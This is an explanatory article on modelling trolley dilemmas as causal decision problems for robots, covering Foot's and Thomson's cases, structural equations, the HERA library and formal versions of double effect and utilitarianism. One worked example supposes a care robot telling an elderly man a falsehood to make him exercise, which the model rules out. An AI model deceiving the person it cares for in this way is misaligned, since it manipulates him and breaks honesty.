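# The trolley problem as a formal decision problem for artificial agents

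## The trolley cases and the parts of a causal decision model

The trolley problem is a group of thought experiments in moral philosophy. In most of them, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can save them only by doing something that kills another person. Philosophers have argued over the cases since the late 1960s, and psychologists have presented them to tens of thousands of people. Computer scientists and logicians represent a case as a small set of variables, with equations for what causes what and numbers for how bad each outcome is, so that a program can work out which options a given moral principle permits.

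### The stories

The first trolley case appeared in a paper about abortion, Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot, an Oxford philosopher, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two narrow tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. She compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it, and can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, the choice is between one death and five. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one man, and that most people would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent one.

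She explained the difference by distinguishing the duty not to injure people from the duty to aid them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he faces a conflict only between duties not to injure, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally less strict than the duty not to injure.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher at MIT, named the problem in 1976. Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, a volume of essays, that she replaced Foot's driver with a passenger who had never set the trolley in motion. In Thomson's 1985 paper, also titled *The Trolley Problem*, the passenger became a bystander. In this version, known as the switch case, the driver faints after his brakes fail, and a person strolling by the track sees the situation and can throw a switch. Doing so will send the trolley down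 a side track and kill the one workman there. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody. On Foot's explanation he ought to leave the switch alone, since he would be injuring one man to bring aid to five, but Thomson felt that he may throw it.

The footbridge case predates the bystander case and comes from Thomson's 1976 paper, in a passage that Panahi quotes in *Could There Be A Solution To The Trolley Problem?* A man named George stands on a footbridge over the track and knows that only a very heavy weight will stop the trolley. The only such weight within reach is a large man watching from the same bridge. George can shove him into the trolley's path, killing him, or refrain and let the five die. When Thomson retold the story in 1985, she reported that everyone she had asked thought the shove impermissible.

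In the same article, Thomson changed the switch case so that the side track rejoins the main track. In this loop case, the workman on the side track is so heavy that his body will stop the trolley before it can reach the five. If the trolley goes straight on, the five are together thick enough to stop it before it reaches him. Some people felt uneasy about turning the trolley here. Thomson did not believe that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference, and concluded that the agent may turn it.

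The layout of that track varies between authors, and anyone who writes the case as equations has to choose one. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) has the side track rejoin the main one before it reaches the five, so the lone workman is safe whenever the trolley goes straight. In Thomson's layout, he is safe only because the five people would stop the trolley before it reached him. She notes in a footnote that without them he would die whatever the agent did.

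### Equal deaths, unequal verdicts

In each of these stories, one person dies if the agent acts and five die if the agent does not, so acting brings what Thomson calls "a net saving of four lives". Lillehammer explains that the trolley problem proper arises when someone compares two cases with the same harms and finds that most people judge them differently. Popular accounts tend to present the problem as a single hard choice.

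Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, measured the difference by showing 70,000 people the switch, loop and footbridge cases on a popular website and asking what the man in each picture should do. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the order was the same in every country. The participants had selected themselves, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the order is more reliable than the percentages. Still, 51% support for the push differs greatly from Thomson's report that "everybody" among her acquaintances was against it, and a formal principle that forbids the push would match the judgement of only about half of this sample.

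Thomson proposed that the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, by means that do not themselves infringe any of that person's rights. Turning a trolley onto a track infringes nobody's rights, whereas toppling a man off a bridge, as George does, infringes his even if he lands unhurt. Thomson also considered whether the difference is that George uses the man he pushes, while the bystander does not use the workman on the side track. On her test, an agent is not using the one person if he could still have saved the five had that person vanished just before he acted. This separates the bystander from George, who could not have saved the five without the man. But the agent in the loop case could not have saved them without the one person either, and Thomson thought that he may turn the trolley, so she did not accept this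 explanation.

The accepted verdicts on the trolley cases are not fully settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Thomson had changed her mind by 2008 and argued that the bystander should not throw the switch. Anyone who tests a formal principle against the accepted verdicts therefore has to specify whose verdicts they are using and what year those verdicts are from.

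### Options, outcomes and utilities

In decision theory, a decision problem lists the actions open to an agent, the states of the world that the agent does not control, and the outcome of each action in each state. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that may not be seaworthy. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. A year aboard a sound boat has a utility of 200, a year aboard an unsound one has 20, and staying at home has 100 whether or not the boat is sound.

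The usual rule for choosing is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, adding up the results for each action, and taking the action with the highest sum. If the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, living aboard has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for not going, so the person should go. An agent who is certain what each action will bring, as the trolley stories stipulate, can skip the probabilities and pick the action with the highest utility.

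In this form, the switch, footbridge and loop cases are the same decision problem. In each, one person dies if the agent acts and five die if it refrains. If utility is minus the number of deaths, acting has a utility of −1 and refraining −5. A rule that depends only on these utilities therefore cannot permit diverting the trolley in the switch case and forbid the push in the footbridge case.

A modeller could avoid this by treating "one dead after a push" as a different outcome from "one dead under a diverted trolley", with a utility of, say, −6. Decision theory allows this. Thoma reports James Joyce's principle that the description of an outcome is incomplete if some further circumstance would change how much the agent wants it. She also reports critics' worry that a theorist who may split outcomes at will can make even circular preferences look consistent, so that the theory hardly constrains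 anybody. The footbridge case would raise a similar problem, because the modeller would first have to decide that pushing is wrong and then choose a utility low enough to make the program produce that answer.

The other course is to leave the utilities plain and add a description of how each outcome comes about.

### Variables, equations and interventions

Consider a lamp plugged into a socket. A switch on the wall controls the socket, and there is a second switch on the lamp's cord. Four variables describe the arrangement, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: *W* (the wall switch is on), *C* (the cord switch is on), *P* (there is power at the socket) and *L* (the lamp is lit). Two structural equations connect them:

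*P* = *W*

*L* = *P* × *C*

A structural equation determines the variable on its left from its causes on the right. Unlike an algebraic equation, it works in only one direction. For example, supplying power to a socket does not move the wall switch that controls it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill with equations that run from the knob and the igniter through the flame to the meat.

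*W* and *C* are exogenous variables, which means that something outside the model sets them. *P* and *L* are endogenous variables, whose values follow from the equations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a causal model as a pair (*S*, *F*). *S* consists of the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables, and the range of values each can take. *F* contains a function for each endogenous variable that computes its value from the values of all the other variables. A context is a choice of values for the exogenous variables. In the context *W* = 0, *C* = 1, the lamp equations give *P* = 0 and then *L* = 0, so the room is dark.

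Such a model is causal because of how it handles interventions. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Suppose the wall switch is off and someone brings power to the socket from the next room. The modeller replaces *P* = *W* with *P* = 1 and solves again. The lamp lights, and the wall switch stays off. If someone instead fits the lamp with a battery that bypasses the cord, the modeller replaces the second equation with *L* = 1, and nothing changes at the socket.

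| What happens | *W* | *C* | *P* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: wall switch off, cord switch on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone turns on the wall switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone sets *P* to 1 from the next room | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone sets *L* to 1 with a battery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Changes pass from causes to effects and never back, so seeing that something has happened supports different inferences from making it happen. A visitor who knows the original wiring and finds the lamp lit can infer that both switches are on, but the person who has just fitted the battery cannot. The one-way rule also gives a definite answer to questions about what would have happened if one thing had been different and the rest had gone on as usual. Thomson's test for using a person is a question of this kind, namely whether the five would still live if we took the man away and changed nothing else.

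The method works only if the equations are not circular. If the power stays on and a light sensor turns the cord switch on exactly when the lamp is lit, then *C* = *L* and *L* = *C*. Both variables can be 1 or both can be 0, so the equations do not determine whether the lamp is lit. If the sensor instead turns the switch off when the lamp is lit, then *C* = 1 − *L* and *L* = *C*, and no assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies both equations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore use only acyclic models, in which the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on those before it. Solving for the variables in that order gives exactly one solution in every context. Modelling a lamp that flickered under its own sensor would require a separate variable for each moment.

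A modeller turns a causal model into a decision model by choosing an action variable, whose values are the agent's options, and attaching a utility to each complete assignment of values. Suppose a person in bed wants to read. Light (*L*) adds 3 to her utility and getting up to reach the wall (*W*) subtracts 1, so her utility is 3*L* − *W*. With the cord switch on, getting up yields 3 − 1 = 2 and staying put yields 0, so she should get up. With the cord switch off, getting up yields −1. The coefficients come from her preferences and the equations from the wiring, and she can be wrong about either one while right about the other.

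Every such model leaves things out. The lamp equations hold only if the bulb is unbroken, and the grill equations hold only if there is oxygen. The modeller assumes that anything without a variable stays in a state that keeps the equations true. Solving the equations correctly therefore does not show that the model is faithful to the situation. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald opens her discussion of how to interpret these models with a remark by Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer that a causal model is a representation, so one may always ask whether it is faithful to what it represents.

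### Two principles in ordinary words

The simplest kind of utilitarian holds that the right act is the one whose consequences are best in total. If all lives count equally and nothing else is at stake, that is the act with the fewest deaths. Lillehammer notes that strict act consequentialists, the wider family to which such utilitarians belong, deny any morally basic difference between the paired cases. On their view the agent must turn the trolley and must also push the man, whereas Thomson said only that the bystander may turn the trolley.

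Double effect is a principle from Catholic moral theology, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. It rests on a distinction between what a person intends and what she merely foresees. In Foot's account, people directly intend whatever they aim at, whether as an end or as a means to an end; other consequences that they see coming they intend only "obliquely". The principle is that one may sometimes bring about obliquely a harm that one may not directly intend. Joseph Mangan set out its conditions in 1949, and in plain words they come to this:

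1. The act in itself, apart from its effects, is good or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The good effect is weighty enough to justify allowing the bad one.

All four have to hold at once. Foot guards against a common misreading with the story of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. The deaths were not part of their plan, but the merchants were still murderers, because earning a living does not outweigh killing the customers.

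In the switch case, the conditions seem to hold. Throwing a switch is neutral in itself, the bystander aims to save the five, the workman's death contributes nothing to their rescue, and five lives outweigh one. The footbridge case fails the third condition, because the five survive only if the trolley hits the man. Foot illustrates the difference with her driver and judge. If the man on the track survives by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver does not go and kill him, whereas a judge whose victim proves hard to hang has to make sure he dies some other way. The loop case is harder to classify, and Awad and colleagues note that many people cannot easily decide whether the death there is intended or merely foreseen.

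### What a program needs that a reader does not

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue for precision on practical grounds, since people will need to give artificial agents some way to judge moral responsibility. The trolley stories philosophers tell are poor instructions for that purpose because they rely on a cooperative reader. Panahi observes that newcomers often propose shouting a warning to the workmen, and that this misses the point. A person who is told this once will stop looking for a third option, but a program has only the options on its list, even if the list is not sensible.

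Readers also assume that other things are equal. Thomson points out that they might not be, since the five could be gangsters in workmen's clothes who have tied the one man to the side track in the hope that somebody will run him over. A human bystander who learned this would reconsider, but a program that has variables only for deaths would still save the gangsters, because a fact without a variable has no effect in a causal model. The same problem arises when engineers apply a trolley verdict to a self-driving car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect observes that the bystander has no special duty to anyone on the tracks. A car, however, may well have special duties to its passengers, and drivers may have accepted risks that pedestrians on a pavement have not.

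The principles need as much clarification as the stories. Mangan's third condition requires that the good effect not come by means of the bad one. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* requires that the good effect follow from the act "at least as immediately" as the bad, and treats the two requirements as equivalent. Suppose an act causes a death in one step and saves five people in two steps by a separate route. The death is not a means to the rescue, so Mangan's condition holds. But the rescue is the less immediate effect, so the encyclopedia's condition, read literally, fails. A programmer has to choose which of the two tests to implement, even if a priest or a philosopher would see what was meant.

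A causal model must also specify what counts as one event. Foot retells a story about potholers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man who is stuck in its mouth. They have a stick of dynamite, and might plead that they never intended his death, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot finds the plea ridiculous, but admits that defenders of double effect will have considerable difficulty saying when something is so close to a harm that intending the one is intending the other. In a causal model, the explosion and the death can share a variable or have separate ones. If they are separate, a program can classify the explosion as the means of escape and the death as only a side effect, and so treat the death as unintended, which is the conclusion Foot rejects.

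## The runaway trolley and the switch as equations

Two equations are enough to describe the switch case. Two groups of researchers published versions of it, in 2017 and 2018, and their equations give the same deaths in each case. The versions differ in how they represent the agent's choice and in how much of the moral content the modeller must supply by hand.

### One action variable or two

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a single action variable, *A*, which is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if he does not. *O*₁ is 1 if the five people on the main track die, and *O*₂ is 1 if the man on the side track dies:

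*O*₁ = 1 − *A*

*O*₂ = *A*

Setting *A* to 1 gives *O*₁ = 0 and *O*₂ = 1, so the five live and the one dies. Setting it to 0 reverses both.

Three yes-or-no variables have eight possible combinations of values, and these equations allow two of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call each complete combination a world, and they assign utilities to worlds, not to single variables. The modeller therefore has to assign utilities to some worlds that the equations rule out. For example, to find out whether the agent would still have pulled the lever if the man on the side track were going to survive, she intervenes to set *O*₂ to 0. She then needs a utility for the world in which the agent pulls the lever and nobody dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no figures for the switch case. They assume only that fewer deaths are better, which is enough to rank pulling the lever first.

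The other model belongs to HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that lets a robot judge actions by several moral principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, give the bystander two action variables, *a*₁ for throwing the switch and *a*₂ for refraining. The variable *c*₁ is true if the one person dies and *c*₂ is true if the five die, so the numbering runs the opposite way from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. The equations are:

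*c*₁ := *a*₁

*c*₂ := ¬*a*₁

The sign := means "is true exactly when", and ¬ means "not". The one dies exactly when the bystander throws the switch, and the five die exactly when he does not. Refraining has its own variable, *a*₂, which appears in neither equation, so refraining causes nothing in this model.

| | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Lindner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options | *A* = 1 or *A* = 0 | *a*₁ or *a*₂, exactly one of them true |
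| The five die | *O*₁ = 1 − *A* | *c*₂ := ¬*a*₁ |
| The one dies | *O*₂ = *A* | *c*₁ := *a*₁ |
| Utilities | on whole worlds; fewer deaths are better | −5 and −1 for the deaths, +5 and +1 for survival |
| Intentions | worked out from the utilities | written in by the modeller |

A second action variable, for refraining, looks redundant only when there are two options, since "not throwing" then already describes refraining. Lindner and colleagues point out that with three or more, an agent who does not throw the switch may be doing something else instead.

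Neither model has variables for the trolley, the position of the switch, or time. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) adds all three in a version of the case written for planning software, which works out sequences of actions. In this version, the tram moves onto one of the tracks at the first time step and hits whoever is there at the second, so the bystander has to pull the lever before the tram moves. With the same utilities, the utilitarian principle and double effect give the same verdicts on pulling the lever as in the earlier models. The two-equation model of the switch case therefore leaves out nothing needed to apply those principles.

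### The parts of a causal agency model

Lindner and colleagues call their representation a causal agency model and define it as a list of six parts, (*A*, *C*, *F*, *I*, *u*, *W*). In the switch case, the parts are as follows.

- *A* is the set of action variables, here *a*₁ and *a*₂. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the same letter for a single variable.)
- *C* is the set of consequence variables, *c*₁ and *c*₂.
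- *F* contains one structural equation for each consequence. The equations must be acyclic, like those of the lamp.
- *I* lists, for each action, what the agent intends in doing it. For throwing the switch the list is {*a*₁, ¬*c*₂}, meaning that the bystander intends to throw the switch and intends that the five not die.
- *u* gives each action and consequence a whole-number utility.
- *W* is the set of options. Each option makes exactly one action true, so the bystander cannot both throw the switch and refrain.

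Some later versions add background variables for facts that the agent does not control, such as whether it is daytime.

The definition requires the list under *I* to include the action itself, and the list may not include both a thing and its negation. The action must also have some causal influence on every consequence in the list, so a bystander cannot throw the switch with the intention of stopping the rain. These restrictions would still allow a modeller to write {*a*₁, *c*₁, ¬*c*₂} for a bystander who has a grudge against the workman and is pleased to have an excuse. The equations and utilities would be the same as before, so they don't determine which list is right.

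The 2017 paper leaves a few entries for the switch case unstated. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) gives them for a trolley with one person on each track. Both actions have a utility of 0, and an agent who refrains intends only to refrain. The same entries fit the five-against-one case.

The good result of throwing the switch is that the five do not die, so the model must assign a utility to ¬*c*₂ as well as to *c*₂. The formal definition in the 2017 paper mentions only variables, but its worked example also assigns utilities to their negations: +1 if the one person does not die and +5 if the five do not.

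### The utilitarian sums

HERA's utilitarian principle permits an option if no other option has a higher total utility. The total covers every consequence variable, whether true or false. If the bystander throws the switch, *c*₁ is true and *c*₂ is false:

*u*(*c*₁) + *u*(¬*c*₂) = −1 + 5 = 4

If he refrains, *c*₁ is false and *c*₂ is true:

*u*(¬*c*₁) + *u*(*c*₂) = 1 − 5 = −4

Throwing the switch has the higher total, so the principle permits it and forbids refraining. If survival had a value of zero, the totals would be −1 and −5, and the ranking would be the same. This calculation uses the equations only to determine who is dead at the end of each option, and the result doesn't depend on how they died.

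### The five clauses of double effect

Double effect also depends on what caused what, so HERA tests for but-for causes. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both are actually true and the second becomes false when an intervention makes the first false. Suppose the bystander has thrown the switch. Forcing *a*₁ to be false makes *c*₁ false and *c*₂ true, so throwing the switch caused the one person's death and the five people's survival.

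The HERA version of double effect has five clauses, because it splits Mangan's condition about intention into a ban on intending anything bad and a requirement to intend something good. In the formulas below, I*c* means that the agent intends *c*, → means "only if", ∧ means "and", and *c* ⇝ *d* means that *c* is a but-for cause of *d*. The letters *c* and *d* can stand for something that does not happen, such as ¬*c*₂.

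| Clause | Formula | Throwing the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The act itself is good or neutral | *u*(*a*) ≥ 0 | *u*(*a*₁) = 0, so it holds |
| 2. The agent intends nothing bad | for every *c*: I*c* → *u*(*c*) ≥ 0 | The only intended consequence is ¬*c*₂, worth +5, so it holds |
| 3. The agent intends something good | for some *c*: I*c* ∧ *u*(*c*) > 0 | ¬*c*₂ again, so it holds |
| 4. Nothing bad is a means to something good | for no *c* and *d*: *c* ⇝ *d* ∧ *u*(*c*) < 0 ∧ *u*(*d*) > 0 | *c*₁ does not cause ¬*c*₂, so it holds |
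| 5. The good outweighs the bad | the utilities of everything the act causes add up to more than 0 | −1 + 5 = 4, so it holds |

The fourth clause takes the most work to check. The only bad effect is the death of the one person, *c*₁, and the only good effect is the survival of the five, *c*₂. To test whether the death is a means to the rescue, the program sets *c*₁ to false and leaves the switch thrown. The equation for *c*₂ contains only *a*₁, which is still true, so the five still survive and the death is not a means to their rescue. Thomson's test for using a person gives the same result.

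With this clause, Lindner and colleagues also choose the reading of the traditional principle that concerns means over the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s reading, which concerns immediacy. The program never counts the steps between an act and its effects, so a death that comes sooner than the rescue is acceptable as long as the rescue does not depend on it.

The bystander with the grudge fails the second clause because his list of intentions includes *c*₁. He throws the same switch with the same results, but the principle forbids it. Defenders of double effect would expect this verdict, but the program reads the man's motives from that list rather than discovering them itself.

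Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel describe the fifth clause as a weaker form of utilitarianism, because it requires a positive total utility but not the highest one. If the bystander has a third option, *a*₃, a brake that stops the trolley before it reaches anybody, then the five die only if he neither throws the switch nor brakes, so *c*₂ := ¬*a*₁ ∧ ¬*a*₃. Braking has a total utility of 1 + 5 = 6, while throwing the switch still totals 4, so the utilitarian principle now forbids throwing the switch. All five clauses of double effect still hold for throwing it, however. None of them compares one option with another, so the principle permits the bystander to kill the workman even when he could brake instead. A human reader would assume that a harm must be unavoidable before it can be justified, but a programmer would have to add that requirement as a sixth clause or run a second principle alongside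 this one.

### Three answers about refraining

The verdict on doing nothing is less clear. In their results table, Lindner and colleagues mark refraining as "not applicable" under double effect. They explain that refraining, as they model it, has no direct consequences, so it makes no sense to apply the principle to it. A few paragraphs later, they write that the principle permits both throwing the switch and refraining in the trolley case, because in both cases the intentions are virtuous and the harm is only a side effect.

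Read literally, the formulas give yet another answer, which is that refraining is forbidden. Refraining satisfies the first clause because its utility is 0, and the second and fourth because it involves no bad intentions and no bad means. It fails the third, which requires the agent to intend something good, because on Lindner and Möllney's entries an agent who refrains intends only to refrain. It also fails the fifth, which requires a positive total, because the total of no consequences is 0.

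The difference would matter to a robot. If the principle permits both options, the robot may leave the switch alone. If it permits only throwing the switch, the robot has to throw it, and double effect, traditionally used to determine when a harm is allowable, becomes a duty to kill one person. If the principle does not apply to refraining, somebody has to decide what the program should do with an option that has no verdict. The traditional wording does not settle which of these is correct, because it was written for acts with two effects and not for a list of options that includes doing nothing.

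### Facts in one place, principles in another

Before HERA, *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (Bentzen, 2016) had reduced the question of whether double effect permits an action to whether a formula is true. HERA extends this to other principles. A program called a model checker takes a causal agency model and a principle, and works out whether the principle's formula is true of a given option. If the workman turns out to have gone home, an engineer can make the equation for *c*₁ always false without changing the principles. Someone who objects to the fifth clause can likewise rewrite it and keep the same model of the trolley case.

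It also means that the same model can serve several principles. The papers on HERA and on action plans apply seven to the switch case:

| Principle | An option is permissible if | Throw | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | no other option has a higher total utility | yes | no |
| Pareto | no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in one | yes | yes |
| Deontological | the action is not bad in itself | yes | yes |
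| Do no harm | the action causes nothing bad | no | yes |
| Do no instrumental harm | nothing bad is a means to the agent's goal | yes | yes |
| Asimovian | no other option would have avoided any of the harm | no | no |
| Double effect | the five clauses hold | yes | unclear |

The Pareto principle permits both options because each spares someone the other kills. The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A robot that strictly followed this principle would have no permissible option in the switch case.

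Lindner and colleagues want several principles for practical reasons. An action that passes all of them is likely to be acceptable to more people, and when the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate and ask a human what is right. It would have to ask in the switch case, because the principles in the table give conflicting verdicts. Counting how many principles support each verdict would not help, because the count depends on which principles the library's writer chose to include.

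The division between facts and principles is not complete, either. Lindner and Möllney note that their deontological principle permits pulling the lever, while many textbooks say deontology forbids it. A modeller can get the textbook answer by giving the action a negative utility. They think this is justified if she regards pulling the lever and causing the man's death as the same thing. The principle's formula stays the same, and the moral disagreement becomes a disagreement about the utility assigned to the action. They conclude that moral judgement depends on both principles and how someone conceives the situation.

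A new principle may also need facts that the old models do not contain. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) adds to HERA Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means. This required extending the causal agency model to include the people an action affects and the agent's goals. The original switch model has a variable for the workman's death but none for the workman. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) judges HERA much more flexible than other attempts to program ethics, but objects that a human must build each causal model in advance and that the agent cannot revise it when circumstances change.

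### Different stories with the same equations

Two stories have the same structure if a modeller can turn one model into the other only by renaming the variables. *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) shows this for the switch case and a dilemma about a woman pregnant with triplets. If the doctors treat her, she dies and the triplets live; otherwise, she lives and the triplets die. If *a*₁ stands for treating her, *c*₁ for her death and *c*₂ for the deaths of the triplets, the equations are again *c*₁ := *a*₁ and *c*₂ := ¬*a*₁. Only the numbers differ, with three deaths instead of five. Treatment totals −1 + 3 = 2 and no treatment totals −2, so the utilitarian verdict is the same as in the switch case. The Pareto principle also gives the same verdict in both cases.

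Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find the trolley and pregnancy dilemmas equally difficult. They asked 60 people online which was harder to decide if the aim was to save lives, and 30 chose each. The boat case has a different structure, because the heaviest passenger drowns whatever the crew does. Of the 60 participants, 44 thought the trolley dilemma was harder than the boat case, and 38 thought the pregnancy dilemma was harder than the boat case. The results fit the prediction, but an even split among 60 people cannot rule out a modest difference, and the participants were rating difficulty, not saying what anyone should do. Kuhnert and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

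When two models have the same structure, the stories they describe share that structure only if the models are good ones. Someone could also write the footbridge case with these two equations, using *a*₁ for the push. The man dies exactly when the agent pushes him, and the five die exactly when the agent does not. Both statements are true, but the push and the switch would then have the same model, because the equations leave out that the man's body stops the trolley.

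### Naming the clause that fails

A program that checks five clauses separately can report which of them failed. Lindner and colleagues built this into a robot called IMMANUEL, which discusses moral dilemmas with people. In one example, a care robot wants an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise, and tells him falsely that it will go to the junkyard if it cannot motivate him. The lie gives him a false belief (utility −1), which motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy (+5). He would not have become healthy without the false belief, so something bad is a means to something good, and the fourth clause fails. IMMANUEL can tell a listener that double effect does not allow the lie because it would "utilize a bad means".

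The robot's explanation depends on how the modeller describes lying. If she holds that lying is wrong in itself, she can attach the −1 to the act instead of to the belief. Double effect still forbids the lie, but the robot would now explain that the lie violates the first clause.

Lindner and Möllney also had the program compute reasons from the formulas. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a necessary reason is one without which the verdict would have been different. With one person on each track, the do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever, and the program's sufficient reason is that the second person's death is bad and that pulling the lever causes it. If the lever killed two people, either death would be a sufficient reason, so neither would be necessary on its own. Under double effect, explaining a verdict on even this small case took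 several minutes on a desktop computer, which is too slow for a robot in conversation.

Writing out the clauses can also expose consequences that nobody wanted. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that ran on Juno, a system that reimplements HERA. During a fire in the dark, the house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, or do both. People leave only if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see. Their safety has a utility of 10, and the lights have a utility of −1 because they use electricity. The developers expected the house to turn on the lights and get everybody out, but it would not evacuate. The fourth clause ruled out the plan because having the lights on counted as a bad consequence, and people needed the lights to see their way out.

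The calculation was correct. The fourth clause contains no threshold, so one unit of electricity counts against a rescue in the same way as a death would. Dennis and Fisher argue that a person asked to approve the equations and utilities could easily have missed this, since each entry looks sensible on its own. The developers of Juno could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making electricity use a separate consequence of the lights being on. Electricity use would then be on a side branch that nobody's escape depends on, and the house would evacuate without any change to the principle or the numbers.

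## What number to give a death

### The value of not dying

The HERA model of the switch case assigns a utility of −5 to the deaths of the five people and +5 to their survival. The first number comes from counting the dead, but the second is harder to justify. Kuhnert and colleagues, who used the same figures, remark that a modeller could also give survival a utility of 0, because the people on the track are already alive and staying alive doesn't improve their condition. Escaping danger, though, intuitively has some positive value. They leave the choice to future experiments and say their findings don't depend on it.

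For the utilitarian principle this is true in general. Let a death have a utility of −1 and let *s* be the survival value of one person. If *D* of the *N* people in a case die, the total is

−*D* + *s*(*N* − *D*) = *sN* − (1 + *s*)*D*

The term *sN* is the same for every option, so the option with the fewest deaths has the highest total whenever *s* is greater than −1. In the switch case, raising *s* from 0 to 1 widens the gap between the two options from 4 to 8 but does not change their order.

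Kuhnert and colleagues' findings concern only the utilitarian and Pareto principles. Neither they nor Lindner and colleagues try double effect with survival at 0, but the calculation is short:

| Throwing the switch | Survival worth +1 and +5 | Survival worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian total (refraining in brackets) | 4 (−4) | −1 (−5) |
| Clause 3: the agent intends something good | ¬*c*₂ is worth +5, so it holds | ¬*c*₂ is worth 0, so it fails |
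| Clause 5: the good outweighs the bad | −1 + 5 = 4, so it holds | −1 + 0 = −1, so it fails |
| Verdict of double effect | permitted | forbidden |

The bystander has the same intention in both columns, and the same people live and die. Double effect forbids the act in the second column only because the modeller recorded the rescue as the absence of something bad instead of the presence of something good.

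If survival has a utility of 0, the fourth clause can never fail in a model where only lives are at stake, because the clause rules out a bad thing that is a means to a good one, and no consequence in such a model has a utility above 0. The program would still forbid the push in the footbridge case, but for the same two reasons as the switch, and the distinction between means and side effects would not affect the result.

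For values between 0 and 1, *s* acts as an exchange rate. The third clause requires only that *s* be positive, but the fifth requires 5*s* to be greater than 1. At *s* = 0.1, for example, the bystander has a good intention but is still not permitted to act, because the rescue is worth 0.5 and the death counts as −1. (HERA accepts only whole numbers, so a modeller would write −10 for a death and +1 for a survival.) Killing one person to save *n* satisfies the fifth clause only if *n* is greater than 1/*s*. With survival at +1, saving two people is enough, while at +0.01 it takes 101. Mangan's condition that the good effect be weighty enough doesn't set the exchange rate, so a modeller who writes +5 beside −5 for symmetry is still choosing one.

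One way to remove the problem is to count a consequence as good whenever it is better than its negation. The survival of the five is then good even if its value is 0, because the value of their deaths is −5. The fifth clause would add the differences, −(1 + *s*) for the workman and 5(1 + *s*) for the others, giving 4(1 + *s*), which is positive for any reasonable *s*. But this repair is simple only because the variables are yes-or-no. If the trolley might kill a person, injure him or miss him, an injury is better than one alternative and worse than the other, so the modeller has to choose a baseline.

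Researchers who try to define harm face the same choice. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, add a default utility *d* to a causal model, and an event harms a person only if he ends up below it. If the agent's action caused outcome *o* where another action would have led to *o*′, the harm is

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*))

with the largest such figure taken over all the alternatives. Suppose each person on the tracks has a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying, and *d* is 1. Throwing the switch harms the workman by 1, and refraining harms each of the five by 1, or 5 in all. A modeller who thinks that people in the path of a runaway trolley are as good as dead might set *d* to 0 for the five. Refraining then harms nobody, and an agent instructed to do the least harm will leave the switch alone. In their companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022),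 they treat the default as something given with the model, and acknowledge that whether an event harms someone depends very much on it.

### Adding up or comparing person by person

A utilitarian total lets the survival of five people make up for the death of a sixth. The Pareto principle allows no such trade. Lindner and colleagues call a consequence good if its utility is above 0 and bad if its utility is below 0. One option dominates another if three conditions hold:

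1. Every good consequence of the other option is also a consequence of this one.
2. This option has a good consequence that the other lacks, or avoids a bad consequence that the other has.
3. Every bad consequence of this option is also a consequence of the other.

The principle permits every option that no other option dominates. In the switch case, each option fails the first condition because someone dies under it who would survive under the other, so neither dominates.

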